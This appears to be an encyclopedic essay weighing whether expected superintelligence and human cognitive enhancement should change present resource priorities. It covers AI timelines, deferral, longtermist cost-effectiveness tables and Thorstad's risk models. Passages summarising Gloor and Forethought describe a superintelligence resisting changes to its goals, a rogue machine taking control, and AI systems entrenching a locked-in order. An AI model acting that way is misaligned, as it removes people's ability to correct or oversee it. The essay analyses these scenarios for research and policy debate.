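# Whether prospects for superintelligence and human cognitive enhancement should shape present resource priorities

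## The question, its origins and the concepts it uses

A superintelligence is a system that greatly outperforms the best human minds at almost every cognitive task. Cognitive enhancement is any intervention that raises human mental ability, including iodised salt and schooling as well as drugs, brain implants and genetic selection. Since about 1960 scientists, and later philosophers and economists, have asked whether the prospect of either should change what people pay for now. If much abler minds may arrive within a few decades, some present spending becomes more valuable and some becomes wasteful, depending on when those minds are expected.

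A donor with $1 million could buy malaria nets, which would protect sleeping children from mosquitoes for the next few years. The donor could instead fund AI safety research, which looks for ways to make powerful AI systems behave as people intend, or embryo genetics research, which might one day let parents have children with greater mental ability. Embryo genetics research is part of reprogenetics, the use of genetic information or editing at conception to influence a future child's traits. A fourth option is an endowment that would earn interest and let trustees decide in 2050 how to use the money. The donor can rank these options on ordinary grounds, such as lives saved per dollar. The question is how much that ranking should change if the donor takes seriously the possibility that machines or enhanced people will soon think far better than anyone alive.

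People with different values can consider this question together. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, describe a "vector field" approach, named after diagrams that show an arrow at every point in space. Here each point is a moral or political outlook, and its arrow is the direction in which the prospect of superintelligence should move someone with that outlook. In their notation, someone who now gives an aim emphasis *X* should give it emphasis *f*<sub>Y</sub>(*X*) in the special circumstances *Y*. The method works only if the arrows form a pattern, because otherwise *f* would only list a separate answer for each outlook and support no general conclusion. A donor who cares most about poverty and one who cares most about science may therefore accept the same argument about which way to shift their priorities and still fund different things.

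### Putting numbers on an uncertain arrival

Any calculation requires an event whose date can be estimated. Most of the literature uses transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation. Luke Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* defines it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition guided Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. The philosopher Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) offers more specific markers: AI that could take over from humanity if its aims were wrong, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chose that threshold because most people would want their plans to pay off before it is reached. An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date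 when transformative AI arrives.

Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A grant with a 10 per cent chance of preventing 500 deaths, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 50 deaths prevented. This is higher than the expected value of a grant that is certain to prevent 40. Some donors would still choose the certain grant, and decision theorists disagree about whether that is a mistake.

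The hazard rate is the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. With a constant hazard of 5 per cent, the chance that the event has still not happened is multiplied by 0.95 each year, so it is 95 per cent after one year, about 90 per cent after two, 60 per cent after ten and 28 per cent after 25. The event becomes more likely than not to have happened in the fourteenth year, but the average wait is 20 years because a minority of very long waits raises the average.

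Forecasts of transformative AI rarely imply a constant hazard. Ord gives about a one-in-five chance that it arrives within five years, a median date of 2038, and a 10 per cent chance that it takes more than a century. Those figures imply a yearly hazard a little above 4 per cent for the first five years, above 6 per cent from then until 2038, and below 2 per cent on average afterwards. The late fall is reasonable because, if decades pass without transformative AI, the problem was probably harder than it looked.

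A discount rate is the yearly percentage rate at which someone values benefits less the later they come. At 3 per cent, a benefit worth $100 today counts for about $74 if it comes in ten years. If there is also a 5 per cent chance each year (the hazard rate) of an event that would wipe out the benefit, its expected worth drops to about $45. The two rates are best kept separate because people disagree about them for different reasons. The hazard rate is a factual estimate that evidence can change, while a discount rate may express only how much someone cares about later years.

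### Four ways the prospect changes the choice

Greater intelligence could end the period in which a project produces benefits, let later minds do the same work more cheaply, make work done before it arrives unusually influential, or raise the stakes. These effects often give the same donor reasons to favor different priorities.

If transformative AI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year, bed nets that last three years will provide an average of 90 per cent of their protection before it arrives. The benefits of embryo genetics would take much longer. If the research takes five years and the resulting children need another 25 to become working scientists, the chance that they start work before transformative AI is about 21 per cent. With a 1 per cent annual chance of arrival, it would be 74 per cent, so the case for funding embryo genetics on these grounds depends very heavily on when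 transformative AI is expected.

Some benefits would last beyond the arrival of transformative AI. A child saved by a bed net will still be alive then, and may gain or lose a great deal from it. The prospect of transformative AI also often reduces a project's expected value by less than people fear. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have real impact. Assuming a one-in-five chance of transformative AI in that time, he calculates that a book project keeps 80 per cent of its expected value. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after they allow for AI, because it is often several times better than the next.

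Deferral means leaving a task to later, more capable minds instead of doing it now. Suppose a scientific problem costs $1 million to solve today and would cost almost nothing once such minds arrive, while each year without a solution forgoes $50,000 of benefit. If the chance of their arrival is 5 per cent a year, the average wait is 20 years, so waiting forgoes about $1 million and, leaving discounting aside, a donor has no reason to prefer either course. At 10 per cent a year, the average wait is ten years, waiting forgoes about $500,000, and deferral is better. But the calculation assumes that the later minds will exist, that they will work on the problem and that the problem can wait. The last assumption holds for proving a theorem but not for preventing malaria deaths, since a child who dies next year gains nothing from a vaccine that a machine designs in 2045.

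Some work has to be done before superintelligence arrives, and for that work the prospect of superintelligence is a reason to hurry. Leverage is how much a unit of work changes the outcome in a given scenario. Suppose early arrival has a probability of 20 per cent and late arrival 80 per cent, and a year of safety research achieves five times as much if arrival is early, because few people are yet doing it. The early scenario then contributes 0.2 × 5 = 1 unit of expected value and the late one 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the less likely scenario accounts for more than half of the total. Ord expects safety and governance work to be more neglected now than later, and thinks that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

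He also warns against taking this reasoning too far. The benefits of slow projects, such as founding a research field, can compound for years if superintelligence arrives late, and he suspects that people who already work on AI risk fund too few such projects.

Bostrom and colleagues argue that superintelligence would raise the limits on growth, health and lifespan so far and so fast that squandering the opportunity would be an unusually large loss. They also think the risk of destruction would plausibly not be very small. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. In a world of eight billion people, a programme that cut the chance of extinction from 10 per cent to 9.99 per cent would save 800,000 lives in expectation. Longtermists, who treat effects on the far future as a leading concern, would add the value of everything that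 might come later. But nobody can measure a change of a hundredth of a percentage point in a risk of this kind.

Higher stakes do not necessarily favour caution. Bostrom and colleagues distinguish the aim that civilisation should eventually reach its potential from the aim that it should do so soon enough to benefit people now alive. Someone who hopes that superintelligence will cure ageing has a reason to want it quickly, while someone who thinks mainly of later generations can accept more delay for the sake of safety.

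### Where the question came from

The argument about timing is almost as old as research on artificial intelligence. In 1960, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wanted support for computers that people could think with, when AI enthusiasts expected machines to do the thinking alone. Licklider (1960) conceded in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* that machines might well come to dominate thought in the distant future, but he expected a "fairly long interim" in which people and computers working closely together would make the main intellectual advances. He cited an Air Force study group, which expected that machines alone would do little thinking of military significance before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he allowed that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

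This is the payoff-period argument, and Licklider used it in favour of investing. He expected the interim to be the most creative period in human history, which made the work worthwhile even if the interim proved short. His evidence that computers could help was thin and, as he admitted, came from a sample of one. In 1957 he recorded his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent hours converting six sets of measurements into a comparable form, then needed only seconds to see the answer.

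Two years later Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, made a broader claim in a report for the Air Force. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) defined its goal as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. He argued that human problems were growing in complexity faster than population or output, and that every other resource of a society depends on its ability to solve problems. A tool that makes 1,000 researchers 2 per cent more effective adds the work of 20 researchers, whatever they are studying. Engelbart wanted to make such gains repeatedly. His first team would build aids for computer programming, then use them to build the next set faster.

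Engelbart closed by arguing that, since society spent great sums on harnessing nuclear power, it should consider developing a discipline for harnessing "neural power", which he thought more important. The argument is attractive, but it needs a rule for when to stop investing in ability. Greater ability to solve problems is worth having because of the problems people then solve, and a donor who always invests in ability never spends money on solving the problems themselves. Engelbart could also offer little proof of how large the gain would be. His report contained a conceptual framework, a research plan and some fictional scenes, including one of an architect designing a building at a screen. He thought the work could begin without cleverer machines or a theory of the mind.

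In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, educating it, and asking it to design a larger and more economical successor. Science would then develop explosively, and people could leave all the hardest problems, including those in medicine, to the machines. This is an early form of the case for deferral. Good also considered the possibility, which he thought unlikely, that machine intelligence would hit a ceiling. The main hope of explosive progress would then rest on "specially bred men and women", he wrote, and these geniuses might find a way past the machines' ceiling. The biological route was therefore presented from the start as a hedge against the failure of the mechanical one.

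The best-known account of an "intelligence explosion" is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that such a machine would set off the explosion because designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers often omit that condition.

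Good then worked out how much spending the machine would justify, which bears directly on the donor's problem. He borrowed an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and used that sum as a unit, the keynes. He suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a megakeynes, or a million times as much, but doubted that anyone would spend more than a millikeynes, or £100 million, to build it. On those figures, the spending breaks even if the chance of success is about one in a billion.

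With a prize that large, almost any probability of success seems enough to justify the spending, which should make a reader suspicious. Good himself raised the main objection, that the sign of the value was uncertain. If a successful machine is as likely to do a megakeynes of harm as a megakeynes of good, its expected value is zero and the whole £100 million is a loss. The expected value depends on the difference between the two probabilities, which Good had no way of estimating.

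The early dates were also wrong. Good guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would appear within the twentieth century. A donor who had treated 1978 as certain, and stopped funding medical research to wait for the machines, would have lost 16 years of progress. These errors are a good reason to plan with a probability distribution over dates instead of a single year, but they are weak evidence about the hazard today, which depends on systems that did not exist then.

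In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave dates in response to the complaint that enthusiasts had been promising superhumanly intelligent machines for thirty years. He listed four ways such intelligence could arise. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might do so together with their users, interfaces might join people and machines so closely that the users counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain.

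Vinge argued that "Intelligence Amplification", his name for building on the human mind, was very likely an easier route to superintelligence than computers alone, the only route most people considered, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. He suggested projects such as mixed teams of people and computers at chess tournaments, better tools for group work, and direct links between nerves and silicon. He said he did not want AI research to lose funding, but wanted people to see that work on networks and interfaces could have equally profound consequences.

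Vinge had hoped to show that amplifying human intelligence was also safer than building artificial minds, but concluded that he could not. One of his reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge noted that humans carry millions of years of evolved competitiveness, so a mind built from scratch might turn out more benign than an enhanced person.

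## Arguments from the value of the long-run future

Vinge could not settle whether machines or enhanced people would be the safer route to superintelligence. The choice matters far more if its result lasts for millions of years, and several philosophers argue that it might. They conclude that donors and governments should spend mainly on improving the far future, and many of them think this means spending on AI. Much of the argument is arithmetic with very large numbers, and the result depends on a few of them.

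### Why a small cut in risk outweighs a long delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom observed in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that stars are burning fuel that an advanced civilisation could use to support people. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has roughly 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10<sup>23</sup> people at once. If each lives for about a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses about 10<sup>14</sup> potential lives. Counting computer-simulated minds would raise the figure to about 10<sup>29</sup>.

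Bostrom concluded that someone who wants to maximise total happiness should put reducing extinction risk ahead of speed, even though the loss from delay seems to give them an overwhelming reason to hurry, because extinction would lose far more. Suppose a settled civilisation would last a billion years and be equally valuable each year. A delay of *d* years loses about *d* billionths of the total, while raising the chance of reaching that civilisation by *p* gains a fraction *p* of it. One percentage point of safety is then worth a delay of about ten million years, and a one-in-a-million reduction in risk is worth 1,000 years. *Astronomical waste*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site, points out that later writers often use Bostrom's title phrase for the loss from extinction, but he meant the loss from delay.

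The ten-million-year figure does not account for the risk of other catastrophes during the delay. If these have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending civilisation each year, a ten-year delay lowers the chance of survival by about one percentage point, which cancels the gain in safety. The argument shows that losing time matters much less than losing safety, but a delay can also reduce safety.

The result also changes on a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. They would lose little from a delay in settling distant galaxies, but a delay of 50 years could deprive them of a cure for ageing. In his 2026 model of when to launch superintelligence, Bostrom weighs this loss against the risk of launching too soon.

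### Strong longtermism and the price of a bednet

*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) turns the argument into a comparison that a donor could use. It defines strong longtermism as two claims about the most important decisions people face today. The first is that every option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future. The second is that every such option does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The paper counts the far future as starting a surprisingly long time from now, perhaps 100 years.

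Their benchmark for near-term good is distributing bednets, which saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They treat this rate as a rough upper limit on what money can do in the near future, though they concede that more speculative projects might beat it. They also leave out any effects that nets have on later centuries.

The comparison also requires an estimate of the expected number of future people. The main estimate in "The Case for Strong Longtermism" is 10<sup>24</sup>, which relies on some chance of settling space or creating conscious digital minds. Its low estimate is 10<sup>18</sup>. Its most cautious estimate, 10<sup>14</sup>, assumes no chance of either development and ten billion people a century for 10,000 centuries.

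The size of the future matters to a donor's decision only if the donor's influence lasts. Greaves and MacAskill call the claim that such influence fades the washing-out hypothesis, and agree that it is true of many decisions. They make an exception for decisions that affect which persistent state the world enters, where a persistent state is a condition that lasts extremely long once it begins. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) compares the world to a golf ball that the wind blows around a putting green until it drops into a hole and stays there. Extinction is one persistent state, and rule by a superintelligence with fixed aims may be another. Someone who makes the world more likely to enter a better persistent state has a lasting effect without having to predict the other events that will affect the world.

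In their AI example, Greaves and MacAskill assume that the chance of an existential catastrophe from superintelligence over the coming century is at least 0.1 per cent, because surveys of experts tend to put it at 1 to 10 per cent. They estimate that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would remove at least one hundredth of that risk. This gives a reduction of 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. The table compares this with their other examples, in expected lives gained per $100.

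| Spending | 10<sup>24</sup> future people | 10<sup>18</sup> | 10<sup>14</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets (near-term effect only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Health systems that can stop pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

In the most cautious column, only reducing AI risk beats bednets, by a factor of 4,000, but it also has the weakest evidence. Astronomers have counted asteroids and estimated how often they hit, but for AI, Greaves and MacAskill say that "no hard quantitative evidence" exists to guide such estimates, and both of their inputs are judgements. The margin leaves a lot of room for error, since spending $1 billion would match bednets even if it reduced the risk by only one in 400 million.

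The comparison also depends on how much others already spend, because the next $1 billion will probably buy less than the first. When Greaves and MacAskill wrote, the only major foundation that focused on these risks spent less than $30 million a year on them. They are not sure that strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its output on the best long-term projects.

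They argue that even if none of the current projects work, a donor could pay for research into which projects would work, or save the money until a good one appears. A critic who rejects their conclusion because nothing would help must be nearly certain that no useful opportunity exists now, will arise later or could be found by looking.

People who reject Bostrom's moral assumptions may still accept part of the conclusion. On a person-affecting view, preventing extinction does not benefit future people, since they would lose nothing by never existing. Greaves and colleagues argue that people who hold this view should still care about AI, because it could determine how well later people live if humanity survives.

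### Is AI the best lever?

Greaves and MacAskill treat AI as one example among several. Lukas Gloor's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues for putting it first. The essay is for both people who want to reduce suffering and people who hope for a very good future. Nobody can predict the next thousand years in detail, so Gloor recommends looking for things that will last and keep responding to events. For example, the founders of the League of Nations failed to prevent another world war, but they influenced the United Nations, which still matters.

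Gloor thinks a superintelligence would be "the ultimate lever" for shaping the long-run future. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system pursuing it keeps that goal, so he expects a superintelligence to resist changes to its goals. It could remain in control for millions or billions of years, and it would probably settle space, which would multiply both the happiness and the suffering at stake. Without such a system, he argues, whatever altruists achieve this decade will "dilute" as societies change or collapse.

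Gloor thinks that even very conservative assumptions give at least a 15 per cent chance that machines will surpass human intelligence this century. If work achieves 20 times as much in that scenario as in the others, the scenario accounts for more than three-quarters of the expected value. The arrival date affects which work can be finished in time but hardly changes the value at stake, since a billion years of control is worth about the same whether it starts in 2035 or 2095.

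Vinding's *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* answers Gloor's essay paragraph by paragraph. Vinding shares Gloor's aim of reducing suffering, but thinks Gloor uses "intelligence" to mean both cognitive ability and the ability to achieve goals in general. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would go no faster and power stations would produce no more energy. Much of that machinery already runs at 15 to 40 per cent of its maximum physical efficiency, so its efficiency can double a couple of times at most. Computing power grew exponentially for decades while economic growth slowed slightly. Vinding therefore doubts that one machine could outgrow the civilisation around it.

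He also doubts that such a machine would keep a single supreme goal. A robot built to play chess would need a huge range of skills to seize resources, and the subsystems that supplied those skills might compete with the original goal, much as human drives compete with one another.

In 2018, Vinding doubted that systems which learn by trial and error would come close to the full range of human cognitive abilities. Progress since then has weakened the case for that doubt, but another of his objections does not depend on it. People with excellent tools could also settle the galaxy and fill it with as much happiness or suffering as a rogue machine could, and Vinding thinks this outcome is more likely. If the stakes are equal, a donor should compare how probable each future is and how much present work can change it. If a rogue machine had a 10 per cent chance of taking control and people had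 a 60 per cent chance of keeping it, work on the machine's goals would have to be six times as effective within its scenario to match the expected value of work on the future that people control.

Gloor and Vinding disagree less in practice than their titles suggest. Gloor does not ask everyone to do technical AI research, and his list of promising projects includes promoting concern for suffering. Vinding agrees with nearly all of that list, and thinks AI deserves some priority, perhaps a great deal, but not more than everything else. In *Thoughts on AI pause*, he sees "massive moral urgency" in preventing horrific futures under AI control, and gives similar weight to preventing the worst human-controlled futures.

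### Changes that last without a catastrophe

Even if people stay in control, the future could go better or worse in lasting ways. Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, under which altruists should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that following the rule can lead to the wrong choice.

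Its example is a strong world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1 per cent to zero but make society permanently more authoritarian, reducing the value of the future by 5 per cent. If surviving without the government has a value of 100, the expected value is 0.99 × 100 = 99 without it and 1 × 95 = 95 with it. Following Maxipok would mean choosing the government even though it makes the future worse in expectation. In the paper's terms, the one-point gain from greater safety is existential impact, and the five-point loss from a worse future is trajectory impact.

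Maxipok would be a good guide if almost every possible future were either nearly worthless or nearly ideal. Bostrom suggested this might be so because sufficiently good civilisations would tend towards the best course. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that a dictator could learn what was right and not care. Different groups might also divide space among themselves. If one put 30 per cent of the star systems to the best use and the others wasted theirs, the future would have about 30 per cent of its potential value, which is neither nearly worthless nor nearly ideal.

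The argument also depends on such differences lasting. Lock-in occurs when civilisation enters a state that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave, and *Beyond Existential Risk* describes two ways it could happen. Rulers could have advanced AI enforce a constitution. Unlike human officials, the AI systems could copy themselves exactly, store backups in many places and check their current goals against the originals. Or groups could claim different star systems. The distances between the systems would make them much easier to defend than to attack, so the first division of territory would be permanent. More generally, according to Forethought's *Better Futures*, early choices could persist because of greater control over the future and less disruption.

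Temporary power could then become permanent. A dictator secure for only ten years might use that time to gain another 20, and advanced AI might arrive during those 20. So money spent now on keeping power dispersed, on treaties that expire unless governments renew them, or on the legal status of digital minds might matter for as long as civilisation lasts, even though little of it would count as preventing extinction.

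According to the paper, lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is an argument about machines nobody has built yet. Human institutions offer only weak support, since Gloor's best examples have lasted decades or a few centuries, and people have amended or replaced many of their rules. A donor also has to know which values are worth preserving, because the wrong ones would last just as long if locked in.

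### What high risk does to the value of the future

All these arguments multiply a small change in probability by the value of a very large future. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) asks how large that future can be if the danger is as great as many longtermists say. Ord, for example, has put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Thorstad assumes a one-in-five chance in every century. He accepts expected value reasoning and the moral importance of future people so that his opponents cannot attribute his conclusion to a difference in ethics.

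The model, which builds on work by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, has three assumptions. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*. Each brings the same risk of extinction, *r*. Nothing after extinction has any value. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving this one and the next is (1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup>, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore:

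*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>3</sup> + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

With *r* at 20 per cent, the terms are 0.8*v*, 0.64*v*, 0.512*v* and so on, and they add up to 4*v*. The future is then worth only as much as four centuries, because humanity is unlikely to survive much longer than that. With *r* at 0.1 per cent, it would be worth 999 centuries.

Now suppose that a project reduces this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Survival secures this century's value, *v*, plus a future that is again worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, and these add up to *v*/*r*. The project is worth the extra chance multiplied by that prize:

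*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

The risk *r* cancels out. A 10 per cent reduction from a starting risk of 20 per cent raises the chance of survival from 80 to 82 per cent. Survival is worth 5*v*, so the gain is 0.02 × 5*v* = 0.1*v*. From a starting risk of 2 per cent, the same proportional reduction raises the chance of survival by only 0.2 percentage points, but survival is worth 50*v*, so the gain is again 0.1*v*. Even removing all of this century's risk would add only one century's worth of value.

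Reducing risk by a given number of percentage points is worth less when risk is high. Taking one point off a 20 per cent risk gains 0.05*v*, while taking one point off a 2 per cent risk gains 0.5*v*. In this model, high risk therefore weakens the case made by people who are alarmed about extinction, though they usually think it strengthens their case.

The model can be applied to Greaves and MacAskill's AI example. With ten billion people in each century and a 20 per cent risk, spending $1 billion to reduce the risk by one in 100,000 gains 500,000 expected lives, while spending it on bednets would save 250,000. AI spending is then twice as effective as bednets, instead of 4,000 times, and such a small advantage means little when both inputs are guesses.

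Thorstad then relaxes the assumptions in his opponents' favour. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, a 10 per cent reduction in a 20 per cent risk is worth 0.5*v* instead of 0.1*v*. If value grows with the square of that number, the reduction is worth 4.5*v*. *High risk, low reward*, a later version of Thorstad's paper, adds growth with the cube of the number, as might happen if people settled space in every direction at once, which raises the figure to 60.5*v*. In each growth model the reduction is worth much more if the starting risk is low. In the original model, reducing risk by 10 per cent in every future century, which is far more than anyone knows how to do, would be worth only five-ninths of *v*.

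### The time of perils

The natural reply is that risk will not stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilisation acquires the power to destroy itself before it learns restraint. If humanity survives that period and later risk is very low, it can expect an extremely long future.

Let the perils last *N* centuries at risk *r*, after which risk falls to a lower level, *s*. The safe future is then worth *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*, and reducing this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth:

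*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>] + *fr*(1 − *r*)<sup>*N*−1</sup> × *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*

The first term is the gain during the perils, which is at most *fv*. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of safety. Thorstad's results for a 10 per cent reduction in a 20 per cent risk depend heavily on the new assumptions.

| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
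|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3*v* | 0.1*v* |

The dangerous period has to be short and the safety afterwards almost complete. Thorstad examines three reasons to expect this and finds them too weak. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they give few details. If the largest countries, each with at least a twentieth of the world's people, acted for all humanity instead of only their own citizens, they would have at most 20 times as many people to protect, and risk has to fall by a far larger factor than that. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, but in his model the danger comes from consumption, while most people who fear extinction blame new technology. Settling other planets would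 protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risk over the next century at one in 10,000, and a machine that had conquered Earth could probably reach Mars.

Of the reasons to expect the perils to end, superintelligence fits the formula best, because it could arrive within this century and end them quickly, perhaps by putting one system in charge that could detect and stop every later threat. If the perils last one century (*N* = 1), a 10 per cent reduction in risk is worth about 20*v* when later risk is 0.1 per cent, and 200*v* when it is 0.01 per cent. The date of arrival matters less than how safe the world becomes afterwards, since arrival in the second century instead of the first lowers these values by a fifth, while making the later world ten times safer raises them tenfold.

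Thorstad sets this argument aside in a footnote in each version of the paper, because he thinks it raises questions about AI too difficult to settle in the space available. This is a large omission, since many of the people he criticises rely on the argument. But under his model, they have to make the demanding assumption that superintelligence is a leading cause of today's danger and would also prevent nearly all later danger for thousands of centuries.

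A donor does not have to be convinced of that for it to affect their decision. Suppose the donor gives a 10 per cent chance to the version worth 200*v* and a 90 per cent chance to constant risk, where the same reduction is worth 0.1*v*. The expected value is about 20*v*, and almost all of it comes from the scenario the donor thinks unlikely. Thorstad's objection is decisive only for someone nearly certain that the perils will not end soon.

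A system that could keep extinction risk near zero for a million years could also keep a set of values in place. Its arrival would make survival enormously valuable, but would therefore also be the event most likely to produce the lock-in that Forethought describes. Anyone who relies on such a system to argue for the value of survival thus has reason to spend on influencing its aims and who controls it, as well as on surviving its arrival.

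### From the far future to a particular grant

Someone who accepts expected value reasoning, counts future people equally and believes that later risk will be very low cannot easily avoid concluding that a tiny reduction in existential risk is worth more than a great many bednets. Philosophical argument can establish this much, so a critic has to say which premise is false, but it gives no reason to believe that a particular grant reduces the risk.

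The results of spending are easier to measure for asteroid detection than for AI safety research. By 2012 NASA's Spaceguard Survey had cost $71 million and tracked more than 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across. Greaves and MacAskill still had to assume how likely a very large impact would be to cause extinction and how much a warning would help, but astronomers could count the asteroids the survey had found. AI safety research has no comparable count. At the rate Greaves and MacAskill assume, a $1 million donation reduces the risk of catastrophe by one in 100 million, which no observation could distinguish from no effect.

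The donor also cannot be sure that a grant will reduce the risk rather than raise it. Ord and others oppose research into deflecting asteroids because the same technology could steer one towards Earth. AI research has a similar problem if work meant to make systems safer also makes them more powerful. If a grant has a 51 per cent chance of reducing the risk and a 49 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount, it keeps only 2 per cent of its calculated value. Even after that reduction, AI spending would do 80 times as much good as bednets on the most cautious of Greaves and MacAskill's population estimates, but only a twenty-fifth as much as bednets if there were a constant risk of 20 per cent a century.

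## Arguments for leaving some work to more capable minds

Someone who thinks the long-run future matters most still has to decide which work to fund this year and which to leave. In 1962, Good imagined people handing their hardest problems to machines. In the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom drew on that expectation to advise researchers on what to do in the meantime.

He argued that the value of a discovery is the value of having the answer sooner than we otherwise would. Suppose a theorem would bring benefits of $1 million a year from the day someone proves it, and a mathematician proves it in 2030. If nobody else would have proved it until 2080, the proof is worth $50 million. If a rival would have proved it in 2032, it is worth $2 million, however brilliant it is. Superintelligence would limit the value of all such work. If a machine would prove the theorem in 2040,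 a human proof in 2030 cannot be worth more than $10 million.

*Superintelligence odds and ends V* (Haggstrom, 2014) quotes the passage from Bostrom most likely to annoy Haggstrom's fellow mathematicians. In it, Bostrom repeats a friend's remark that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner "was capable of accomplishing something important, and that he didn't". Bostrom thought this harsh but partly true, because a medallist may have spent a lifetime on a problem that was attractive mainly because it was difficult. He thought the same of parts of philosophy.

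Some problems, such as the fundamental nature of reality, are timeless, in that an answer in 2060 would be worth about as much as one in 2030. Others are time-sensitive, and making superintelligence safe has an obvious deadline. Bostrom suggested that thinkers postpone the timeless problems and work on raising the chance that competent successors will exist to solve them, preferring projects that look good on many assumptions. He thought that even moderately enhanced people would do better than today's philosophers, so the argument does not depend on machines. He was suggesting this for some of the best minds, at the margin, and added in a footnote that he did not want everyone to give up pure mathematics.

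### What readers objected to

Haggstrom found the argument wise on reflection, but noticed that it gives odd results when two people make the same discovery. Friends of his proved Parisi's conjecture, a problem in probability, and another team announced a different proof on the same day. Suppose the proof would have taken ten more years without either team. Neither team alone brought it forward, since the other's proof would have appeared that day anyway, yet together they brought it forward by ten years. A funder deciding beforehand can avoid the puzzle. If each team independently has an even chance of success, funding one brings the proof forward by five years on average, and funding both brings it forward by seven and a half.

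A commenter on Haggstrom's post made the more practical objection that nobody knows how soon a theorem will be needed. Google's original method of ranking web pages relied on the Perron–Frobenius theorem, then about 90 years old. The commenter thought that discovering the theorem 50 years later would have done no harm, but that a delay of 200 years would have. Haggstrom replied that researchers always face this kind of uncertainty when choosing topics. The objection is also weaker the sooner superintelligence is expected, because a theorem that nobody will use for 90 years can wait if superintelligence arrives in 20.

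Haggstrom's own best objection was that the process of discovery might matter more than the result, and that ordinary humans might have to carry it out. As an amateur chess player, he enjoyed games between grandmasters far more than games between stronger computers. But he doubted that taxpayers would fund mathematics for mathematicians' enjoyment. Another commenter answered that the aim of mathematics is to understand structures, and that proven theorems are a by-product.

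The computer scientist Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, argued for putting off work on AI safety. *Superintelligence 29*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, includes his comment that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought the problem might be hundreds of years away and saw no productive way to start. A member of the group replied that overcrowding on Mars would be easy to see coming, whereas the moment when AI safety work becomes possible might be hard to recognise and might come too late for the work to help.

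### When to set out for a distant star

Ng argued that early work can be so inefficient that it is better to wait. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, had already studied a version of this problem in which the gain from waiting can be calculated. If spacecraft keep getting faster, a crew that leaves today may find on arrival that people who left later have already settled the planet. If every crew expects this, nobody ever leaves, which Kennedy called an incentive trap.

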